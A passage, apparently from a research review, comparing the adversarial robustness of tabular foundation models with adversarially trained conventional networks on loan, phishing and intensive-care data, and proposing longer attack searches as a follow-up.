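Even when defended with CAA examples, the foundation models did worse than the best adversarially trained conventional networks, which reached 69.9% on loans, 91.8% on phishing and 66.6% on intensive care. The phishing figure comes from the TabNet model with many false alarms, but STG reached 89.8%. Adversarial training made some conventional networks almost useless, but this did not happen to either foundation model.

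The AICL figures come from searches of 100 generations. Longer searches considerably lowered the undefended models' robust accuracy on phishing, so the 69.4% and 75.6% could fall too. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treated no feature as immutable, so it can't establish how robust these models are under realistic constraints. A more useful follow-up would attack the AICL models for 1,000 generations and also test them on adversarial examples made for other models, since such examples clearly revealed the loan forest's weakness.
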